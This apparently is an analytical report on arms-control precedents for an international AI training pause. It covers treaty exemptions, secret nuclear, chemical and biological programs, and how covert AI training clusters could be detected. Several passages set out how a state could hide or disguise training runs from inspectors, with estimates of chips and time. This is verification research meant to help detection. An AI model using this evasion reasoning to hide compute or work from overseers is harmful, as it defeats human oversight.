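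No country has yet used paragraph 14, so there is no record of abuse, but that may change. Philippe expected Brazil to be the first to use it. Australia became the second candidate in 2021 through AUKUS, a pact under which the United States and Britain will help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea became the third in late 2025, according to Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*.

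A paper criticizing AUKUS, which the IAEA also circulated, estimates that the project needs four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. That is enough for 160 bombs at 25 kilograms each, the quantity the agency itself uses as a yardstick. The figure measures how much material would be outside safeguards and is not evidence that Australia wants a bomb. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, and the partners plan to deliver the reactors as sealed units, from which it would be very hard to remove bomb material unnoticed. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb, but it has its own enrichment plants.

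China has led the criticism. Its mission in Vienna held a workshop on AUKUS in April 2025 that drew representatives of 33 member states, according to another IAEA document. China's own nuclear submarines don't raise the same questions, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state.

Paragraph 14 probably made the NPT easier to accept for industrial countries that wanted to keep the option of naval reactors. The claim that the treaty would have collapsed without it is harder to support.

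An AI version would let a government remove chips from monitoring for a military use that the pause allows. A navy might say it needs 10,000 H100-equivalents at a classified site to run a model that analyzes sonar recordings, and promise not to train anything there. Inspectors would know how many chips the site had but not what they were running. This would be much riskier than the uranium version. The IAEA assumes for planning purposes that a state would need one to three months to turn the highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel into bomb parts. The chips would need no conversion, and at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, all 10,000 could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about three days.

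A cap on the exempt chips would help only if it were very small. To make a 10^24 FLOP training run take at least a year, the cap would have to be about 80 H100-equivalents per country, or lower if engineers used faster, less precise arithmetic. No large military would find so few chips worth negotiating for. A larger military exemption would need some way to check that the chips were not being used for training, which would make it unlike paragraph 14.

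### Permitted chemical research

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, does not let any class of states keep chemical weapons. The United States, which had more than 29,000 tonnes of poison gas, and Russia, which declared about 40,000, had to destroy all of it under inspection. But the convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, and some military purposes remain legal. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000) follows the convention in permitting, among other purposes, protection against chemical weapons and any military purpose that does not depend on poisoning people.

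The strictest rules cover the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list of substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may make and keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never hold more than one tonne in total. It may have a single small-scale facility for making them, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 liters. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year need not be declared if the work is for research or medicine, but not if it is for protective purposes.

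Inspectors visit the declared sites. By the end of October 1997, six months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, they had visited 23 facilities that made small quantities of highly toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. The biological weapons ban also permits protective research, but it sets no quantity limit and has no inspectors.

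Armies would probably not have accepted the CWC without this exemption. Several countries suspected of having chemical weapons stayed outside the convention, so armies still needed protection against them, and an army cannot be sure that a gas mask stops sarin unless someone tests it with sarin.

About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so the one-tonne limit allows 100 million lethal doses on paper. On a battlefield most of the agent would miss, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tonnes. The limit is therefore more than a laboratory needs and enough for assassinations, but far too small for the kind of war those stockpiles were for. No government is publicly known to have built an arsenal out of its declared protective research.

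The nearest equivalent for AI would be one declared laboratory per country, with a fixed number of chips, where a government could build otherwise forbidden models to study defenses against them. Its research could include cyber defense and testing whether a model will deceive its operators. The draft by Scher and colleagues already exempts safety tests but does not confine them to one site per country.

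Limiting the size of the laboratory would achieve less for AI than it does for chemical weapons, because a government could copy a trained model onto every chip it owns, whereas it would have to manufacture each additional tonne of VX. An AI version of Schedule 1 would need to keep the models inside the laboratory and let inspectors confirm that they had stayed there.

### Weapons research without explosions

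The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but not designing warheads, building them or studying how they age. The treaty has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The United States has nevertheless held no explosive nuclear test since 1992.

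American scientists carry out *subcritical experiments* instead. In tunnels under the Nevada desert, they use ordinary explosives to shock small amounts of plutonium, arranged so that any chain reaction dies out. The condition is simple to state. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to k more, then k², then k³, and the total comes to

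1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each fission causes an average of 0.9 more (k = 0.9), one fission leads to an average total of ten, including the first. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until the material blows itself apart, as in a bomb. The United States has carried out more than 30 subcritical experiments, in which k stays below 1, since 1997. Its laboratories combine the results with computer simulations to judge whether old warheads still work.

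This permitted research helped persuade the American government to support the treaty. When President Clinton endorsed a ban on all nuclear explosions in 1995, he paired it with a commitment to fund the laboratories' work on the stockpile. The United States signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999. The permitted research also contributed to India's refusal to sign. Indian diplomats argued that the treaty let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in laboratories. India tested its own bombs in May 1998.

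Abuse is difficult to establish because a subcritical experiment and a very small nuclear explosion look much the same from outside. Both can take place in an underground steel vessel with hardly any seismic signal. The US State Department has accused Russia of tests that released nuclear energy, but Russia denies it and no public evidence settles the matter. The American laboratories have stayed within the rule as Washington interprets it, but they have kept their designers in practice and are developing a new warhead, the W93, that the government does not expect to test with an explosion.

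A pause modeled on the test ban would forbid large training runs but let state laboratories continue small experiments. Those experiments can produce better training methods, which make every permitted run more powerful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 81 times as many operations, or about 8 × 10^25, at the start of the pause. A single discovery can exceed that yearly gain. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

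Progress might slow under a pause, since researchers also need large computers to test their ideas. But if only state laboratories could continue this research, their governments would gain methods that nobody else had. Scher and colleagues would ban the research for states as well as companies.

### The American law of 1998

The draft of the CWC that Vice President George Bush presented in Geneva in 1984 called for challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. In 1998 Congress gave the president the right to refuse inspections in the United States.

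Congress had to pass a law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, to give treaty inspectors the legal power to enter American factories. Under section 307, now in the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility" after deciding that the inspection may threaten national security. The section does not require the president to give evidence or reasons. Under another section, if a site's owner refuses consent to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before the inspection.

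Under Section 304, inspectors may take samples but may not send them to any laboratory outside the United States (U.S. Code). Congress also reduced the number of chemical plants that had to report to inspectors. American officials had informally agreed with other governments that mixtures containing less than 30% of certain risky chemicals could go unreported. Smithson reported in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that Congress raised this threshold to 80%.

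The convention still requires the United States to accept challenge inspections, so a president who used section 307 to refuse one would violate the treaty, even though American law permits the refusal.

The sample rule matters in disputed cases, where a full analysis by independent laboratories might be the only convincing proof. Inspectors bring their own instruments and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but those instruments had an incomplete database of chemicals, and member states had insisted on limiting what they could detect. American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory so that inspectors could analyze samples on the spot. Smithson doubted that other governments would trust an American laboratory's analysis of an American sample.

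Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001), writes that the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the convention ratified. The Congressional Research Service (2002) explained that the exemptions were meant to protect national security and trade secrets. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspections, but members of Congress held out. Ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can demand concessions even when the organizations with secrets to protect are satisfied.

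No president is publicly known to have used section 307. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years, and none is known to have requested one since. The exemptions did damage because other countries copied them. By 1999 two countries had told José Bustani, the head of the inspectorate, that they would copy the sample rule. Tucker named India and Russia as having begun to copy the exemptions.

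India's law contains similar exemptions. Section 19(7), in NACWC's *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, bars inspectors from sending samples to any laboratory outside India. Section 4 lets the government refuse inspections, but only of chemical weapons production facilities, so it covers less than the American clause. It also allows refusal over a threat to India's "economic interests", which the American clause does not. The Parliament of India passed the law in August 2000, less than two years after the American act. India might have wanted these powers anyway, but Washington could not credibly object after adopting its own exemption in 1998.

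The exemptions did not stop chemical disarmament. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, and inspectors could watch the destruction because it took place at declared sites. A right to refuse inspections matters for undeclared sites, where a secret AI program would be.

If Congress wrote a similar law for an AI pause, the president could turn inspectors away from any data center in the country, including commercial ones. A rule like the one on samples would keep training logs and copies of models in the United States. That rule would be easier to defend than the chemical one, because a copy is a working model, which a government would have good reason not to release. The 1998 act also puts "research data" off limits unless the convention requires access. That may hinder an inspector little at a chemical plant, but at an AI laboratory the training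 code and experiment records would be much of the evidence.

Other governments could guard against this by asking to see each country's implementing law before the pause takes effect in that country. They could not do this with the CWC, because it became binding on the United States in April 1997, almost 18 months before Congress passed the implementing law.

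## Secret research under past bans and moratoriums

Instead of asking for an exemption from a ban, some governments have hidden the work it would have stopped, and others have decided in private that the ban did not cover their work. Four cases are well documented: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61, the ban on biological weapons, the Russian nerve agent Novichok, and Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. In all but the Iraqi case, the governments had helped to make the rules.

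### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is the nearest precedent for an AI pause, because governments stopped a military activity while they negotiated a permanent ban. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on October 31, 1958. The Soviet Union followed after two more tests in November, and Britain stopped too. Each government made its own public promise, with no joint text defining a nuclear test and no inspectors.

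Within a year Los Alamos, the American laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, wanted to do something close to a nuclear test. A bomb's nuclear core sits inside ordinary explosives, and if a crash sets those explosives off at a single point, the core should not produce a nuclear blast. In June 1959 two designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that some weapons might fail this standard. Four weapon systems already in service were in doubt. The laboratory's computers were too crude to determine whether they met the standard, and the moratorium ruled out a normal test.

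*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory got around the problem. In a *hydronuclear experiment*, scientists set off a weapon's explosives around a core that contains much less uranium or plutonium than a bomb needs. The Los Alamos team began with so little of this material that no nuclear reaction could occur. They added slightly more for each firing until they detected a small reaction, and used that result to estimate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

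Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wanted assurance that President Eisenhower understood what he was approving. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower that no experiment would release more energy than a pound of high explosive, and Eisenhower agreed. Officials did not announce the program but planned to have an announcement ready in case they needed one. On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower told the public that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments". This was accurate, but few listeners would have guessed that the experiments included blowing up plutonium underground. Two days later, Bradbury received word that such experiments were "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

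Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments from January 1960 until the moratorium collapsed, and the Livermore laboratory carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive, roughly one 80-millionth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Almost nobody outside the laboratory noticed the program until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, mentioned it in a 1976 memoir.

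It is hard to call the experiments cheating, because nobody had defined a nuclear test. Thorn and Westervelt propose that a nuclear explosion should mean a release of nuclear energy at least comparable, weight for weight, to that of high explosive, and the experiments did not meet that standard. Both men worked at Los Alamos and had reason to defend the lab's work, but Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, also said that these were not bomb tests. The experiments also made weapons safer. When a B-52 crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosives in one of its bombs went off without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely if the experiments had not led engineers to modify the weapon.

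Still, the United States interpreted its promise in secret, and the Soviet Union could not have checked that interpretation. The experiments also helped Los Alamos rebuild a testing team that had begun to disperse, which helped when full tests resumed. A government could face a similar choice during an AI pause. If engineers found a dangerous flaw in a model the army already used, and could study it only by training a larger model, officials would be tempted to justify the training run as a safety experiment and keep it secret.

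The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume nuclear testing before it openly ended the moratorium. It announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded the first bomb two days later. The British Foreign Office said that the Russians "must have been making active preparations while still talking at Geneva", in a statement reported in Papers Past. Within a week, American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow had probably made the decision in late July, after many months of contingency work at the test sites, according to the U.S. State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

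President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States took two weeks to respond with a small underground test of its own. It was unclear at the time whether the Soviet Union had also tested in secret during the moratorium. The CIA (1961) cited an April intelligence study of that possibility, but in its September estimate it still described only what would follow "if" secret tests had taken place.

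The preparations did not violate the moratorium, which covered only the tests themselves. Eisenhower had also said at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing after giving notice. An AI pause that restricted only training runs would allow similar preparations. A state's military could write the training code, collect the data and install the chips while diplomats negotiated, then start the run on the day the state withdrew.

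### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The final treaty allowed protective work, such as making vaccines, but assigned nobody to check whether the work was really protective.

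The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. By then the Soviet Union had decided to break the treaty. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet germ weapons program.

The military did not push for this alone. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Decades of official pseudoscience had left Soviet genetics far behind, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues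 said he was interested in weapons mainly as a way to gain funds and influence. A pause that ended civilian work on larger AI models would give some researchers the same reason to approach their armed forces.

A second possible motive was fear that the Americans were cheating. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, American agencies had a double agent falsely tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive program. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by midyear. Leitenberg calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that it did not affect their decision. The Central Committee papers that have since become public do not mention the scheme.

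The Soviet program had 40 to 50 facilities under several ministries and a testing island in the Aral Sea. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, reported that it employed tens of thousands of people. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order to start. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents, along with systems to deliver them.

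Much of the research took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in 1973. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes it as a drug and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work, with about half its staff working on weapons and half on cures. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, and many employees were told that it also did secret defensive work. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, only about 30 were cleared to know that the purpose was offensive, though others could presumably guess.

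### From the Sverdlovsk leak to the failed inspections

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. The outside world first heard of it that October from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). As more reports emerged, American analysts, who had not recognized the accident when it happened, went back to their satellite pictures from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

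Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept foreigners out of the city. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced that the anthrax had come from the compound. His doubts were reasonable, because the reports were mostly second-hand and American officials were also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators never substantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

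Meselson changed his mind after Russia let his team into the city in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the compound. Independent scientists had taken 15 years to publish strong proof of an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city.

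Even then the map could not prove that the compound was making weapons, since vaccine researchers also keep anthrax. The evidence for weapons came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the program. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers on the Soviet biological weapons program. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans, but the defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials, and the diplomats backed down. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with the written line "We have no biological weapons". Leitenberg counts as many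 as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo papers indicate that he knew about it. Military officials were also lying to him about parts of it.

*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), an account by a British weapons inspector, describes a visit by American and British representatives to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Months of negotiation over the terms had given the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming that the laboratories were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted that they were working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the staff said that milling machines were for grinding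 salt.

Boris Yeltsin, who was party chief in Sverdlovsk when the leak happened, admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992 and to the public that May, 17 years after the treaty took effect. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Agreement, in which they agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site, with visits to military sites to follow.

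On the next visits, in 1993 and 1994, the visitors found aerosol test chambers, production halls built to withstand attack, and space for machines that fill weapons. But the agreement entitled them to only four sites at a time, and the parties came to define a site by its legal owner. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors could not fully explore suspicious buildings next door because these belonged to other organizations. Defining sites this way would also make it easy to hide military work at a data center, where a company and a defence ministry may rent neighboring halls.

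Russia also demanded return visits to American and British facilities, and then insisted that the parties agree on detailed rules before anyone could enter a military site. They never agreed, and the process lapsed in 1996. Kelly thought that the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account but had not produced a "smoking gun". When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody could be certain that the program had ended.

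### American biodefense projects

In the 1990s the United States began secret projects that came close to the BWC's limits, though on a far smaller scale. Miller and colleagues disclosed them in the New York Times on September 4, 2001.

- In *Clear Vision*, which began in 1997, the CIA built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested how well it spread its contents. The model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.
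- In *Project Bacchus*, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. They wanted to see how easily a terrorist could do the same.
- Under *Project Jefferson*, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had created, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. It had not made the strain when the story appeared.

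The United States tested the bomblet and the factory only with harmless substitutes for germs. Nobody has produced evidence that it meant to build an arsenal.

Lawyers disagreed about Clear Vision because the BWC has separate rules for germs and for weapons. A country may keep germs in types and quantities that it can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The rule on weapons has no such clause, but it covers only equipment meant to spread germs or toxins in war or for another hostile purpose. The CIA's lawyers argued that a replica built for study had no hostile purpose. A State Department official replied that the treaty banned even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The White House accepted the CIA's view while the project was under way, but officials reopened the question afterward and could not agree.

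Experts on the treaty were also divided. James Leonard, who led the US delegation that negotiated it, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" (Brugger, 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). Hoinkes has a point about the bomblet, because if good intentions excuse a weapon, any government can claim to have them. The Soviet Union and Iraq both described their germ programs as defensive. The case against the Nevada factory is weaker, since it made no dangerous germs and was not a weapon.

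Supervision was poor. Former officials told the Times that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada factory to the White House and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects. Diplomats told Rissanen (2002) that the United States also left the work out of the annual declarations that BWC members make to build confidence. Because those declarations are a political commitment and not a legal duty, the omission did not breach the treaty, but it left other governments with no way to distinguish the projects from something worse.

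The projects may also have helped keep the BWC without inspectors. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare their biodefense sites and open them to inspection. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping the projects secret was a significant reason. A Pentagon spokeswoman answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether there was a connection, and said the protocol would have made biodefense very hard. If the officials were right, the wish to hide research that was probably mostly legal helped block inspections that could have exposed violations.

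An AI pause would need to settle in advance whether it permits defensive work. Some of that work would involve building what the pause forbids, such as a model trained to break into networks so that engineers can learn to stop it. Each government would trust its own intentions in doing this work but not its rival's.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed Novichok, a family of nerve agents, in a secret program called Foliant. Scientists told Will Englund, then a Moscow correspondent for the Baltimore Sun, that the work began in 1987, just as the Soviet Union was promising to halt its chemical weapons programs. The chemists worked at a state institute in Moscow and tested the agents in southern Russia and Uzbekistan. They told Englund that one version was ten times as powerful as VX. Englund described the episode years later in the NZ Herald.

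Vil Mirzayanov had worked at the institute for more than 25 years. In September 1992 he and another scientist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed the program in a Moscow newspaper. They also told Englund, hoping that Western attention would protect them. Western experts were skeptical. In a longer report published on October 18, Englund wrote that the research was continuing even as Russia joined other countries in presenting the Chemical Weapons Convention to the United Nations. Lowry (2018) reprinted the report in *Novichuk*.

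Security officers arrested Mirzayanov four days later. The charge was disclosing state secrets, but he could not learn which ones because that information was also secret. They released him on November 3. The following March, the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made his disclosures a crime, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs*, an article on the persecution of Russian scientists. The authorities jailed him again in January 1994 and dropped the case on March 11, after the United States and Germany protested. The official ground was that he had committed no crime, according to Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*.

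Russia's legal position was better than this treatment of Mirzayanov suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not take effect until 1997. Mirzayanov said the work violated a 1989 understanding between Bush and Gorbachev to end production and destroy stocks, Times Higher Education reported. But the formal agreement they signed in 1990 never entered into force. The government said it had never given up defensive research and was not stockpiling Novichok. "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules," General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament, told Englund.

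That defence expired in 1997, when Russia joined the convention. By 2017 Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, but it never declared Novichok. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that Novichok did not exist, although, as Proekt points out, Russia had once tried Mirzayanov for revealing it. The convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals in 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov spoke publicly about them.

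Other countries therefore learned about the program from Mirzayanov's disclosure, but the program continued. Inspectors had watched the destruction of the world's largest chemical arsenal but had no similar access to the research behind a newer weapon. Under an AI pause, a government could shut down its biggest training clusters in front of cameras while a small laboratory kept improving its methods.

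### Iraq's nuclear program

Iraq is the only one of these cases in which international inspectors were already working in the country. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, and thousands of people worked on it.

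The inspectors' job was to confirm that Iraq's declared nuclear material was still where Iraq said it was, and it was. They had no routine right to enter buildings that held no declared material, even at Tuwaitha, where some of the secret research took place. At other sites, Iraq separated uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War as too inefficient. Western intelligence agencies were watching for more modern equipment and missed most of the program. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

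Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment program because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to accept inspections anywhere. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told the Americans about the magnets used for enrichment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to enriching uranium the next month. It had made less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, most of it not nearly enriched enough for a bomb.

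Four years of almost unlimited inspections had not uncovered Iraq's whole program. Iraq disclosed more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in August 1995. It said that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash program to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA seal and build one bomb within months. Inspectors had checked that fuel in November 1990 and found nothing missing.

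The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States choose whether to adopt it, but those that do must report much more, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit any building at a declared nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and they may take samples elsewhere to look for traces of secret work. The protocol shifted the agency's focus from whether a state's declaration was correct toward whether it was complete.

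An AI pause that let inspectors visit only declared data centers would repeat the arrangement that failed in Iraq. Inspectors could read every log at those sites and still not know about an undeclared cluster nearby.

### How each program came to light

| Program | Status under the rule | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hydronuclear experiments | Arguably allowed; no definition of a test | 16 years | A former official's memoir |
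| Soviet preparations to resume testing | Allowed | Many months | Moscow's own announcement |
| Soviet biological weapons | Clear violation from 1975 | 4 years to first suspicions of an accident, 14 to a detailed account, 17 to an admission | An accident, then a defector |
| American biodefense projects | Disputed | About 4 years | Journalists with official sources |
| Novichok | No binding ban until 1997 | About 5 years | An insider who went to journalists |
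| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Clear violation | About 10 years | Inspectors after a lost war, helped by defectors |

People with inside knowledge contributed to every exposure except that of the Soviet test preparations. Satellites and intercepted signals were more useful for raising suspicions and checking what insiders said. Western governments had collected worrying intelligence on Soviet germ weapons by the mid-1980s, but Kelly writes that only Pasechnik's defection got the attention of senior leaders. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, could confirm that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors in 1991 because he had been one of them.

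Routine inspections exposed none of these programs, but this is limited evidence against inspections because only Iraq was subject to them and its inspectors had a narrow mandate. Once they had wider powers, they found most of Iraq's program within months. The insiders also came forward only when they chose to. Pasechnik left when the Soviet bloc was falling apart and Mirzayanov spoke after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so a more stable government might have kept both secrets for longer.

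Suspicions of cheating can also be wrong. Besides "yellow rain", the best-known example is the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had revived its weapons programs, which helped to start a war and proved false. Enforcer states also did not always cheat. The United States destroyed its biological arsenal, and Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never found the secret American program it had been told about.

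The biggest problem with these cases is that they include only programs that someone discovered. Paxton and Yassif write that it has been extremely hard to identify even probable developers of biological weapons because the BWC has no monitoring. Leaving out programs that stayed secret makes secrecy look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose governments started 100 secret programs in the same year, and each had a 5% chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, about 36 would still be secret. The other 64 would have stayed secret for about nine years on average, but the average for all 100, once all were exposed, would be 20 years.

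## How large a secret AI program could be before it was found

The Soviet Union could pass off germ weapons plants as drug companies because the two need similar buildings and staff. A secret program to train large AI models would be harder to disguise, since it would need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. The number of chips would depend on the model the government wanted and how long it was willing to wait. A pause can rely on detection only if other governments can find every site big enough to train a dangerous model, and better training methods keep reducing the size needed.

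### What gives an AI program away

A secret program would leave its first trace when it bought chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A few companies design the chips and a few more build them into servers, and all of them keep sales records. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified program will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

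Large sites are also visible from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for a large hall with a flat, pale roof, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. A building of that size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Pictures taken over time also show the construction. Satellites cannot see the chips, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that pictures reveal little about how many chips a building holds or how much power it uses.

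Electricity use is harder to disguise. An H100 draws 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat that thermal sensors can detect. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs transmission lines like those that serve an aluminium smelter, and even public satellite images show them. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to make sure none has become a data center. Older data centers are poor hiding places because racks of AI chips draw 30 to 250 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts. The owner would have to rebuild first, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

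Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so a training site also needs fast switches and cables, which leave purchase records. Engineers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites. This creates heavy data traffic between the sites, but it also means inspectors can't ignore a site just because it is too small to do the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of sites with 5,000 chips each and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

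Finally, Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier AI research, so rivals might notice if some of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

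A data center also employs builders, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to uncover violations. All three need little new technology, but the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear. It says that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It treats satellite pictures only as a supplement.

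### What a site could do at each size

The speed of a chip depends on how precise its arithmetic is. In *FP8*, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, an H100 can do almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second, about twice as many as with 16-bit numbers. If engineers keep the chips busy 50% of the time, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, each chip does just under 10^15 useful operations a second. For 16 chips the sum is

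10^22 FLOP ÷ (16 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. With ten thousand chips, the same run takes about 28 hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 117 days. Under the more cautious assumptions used earlier (16-bit arithmetic and 40% efficiency), every run takes about two and a half times as long.

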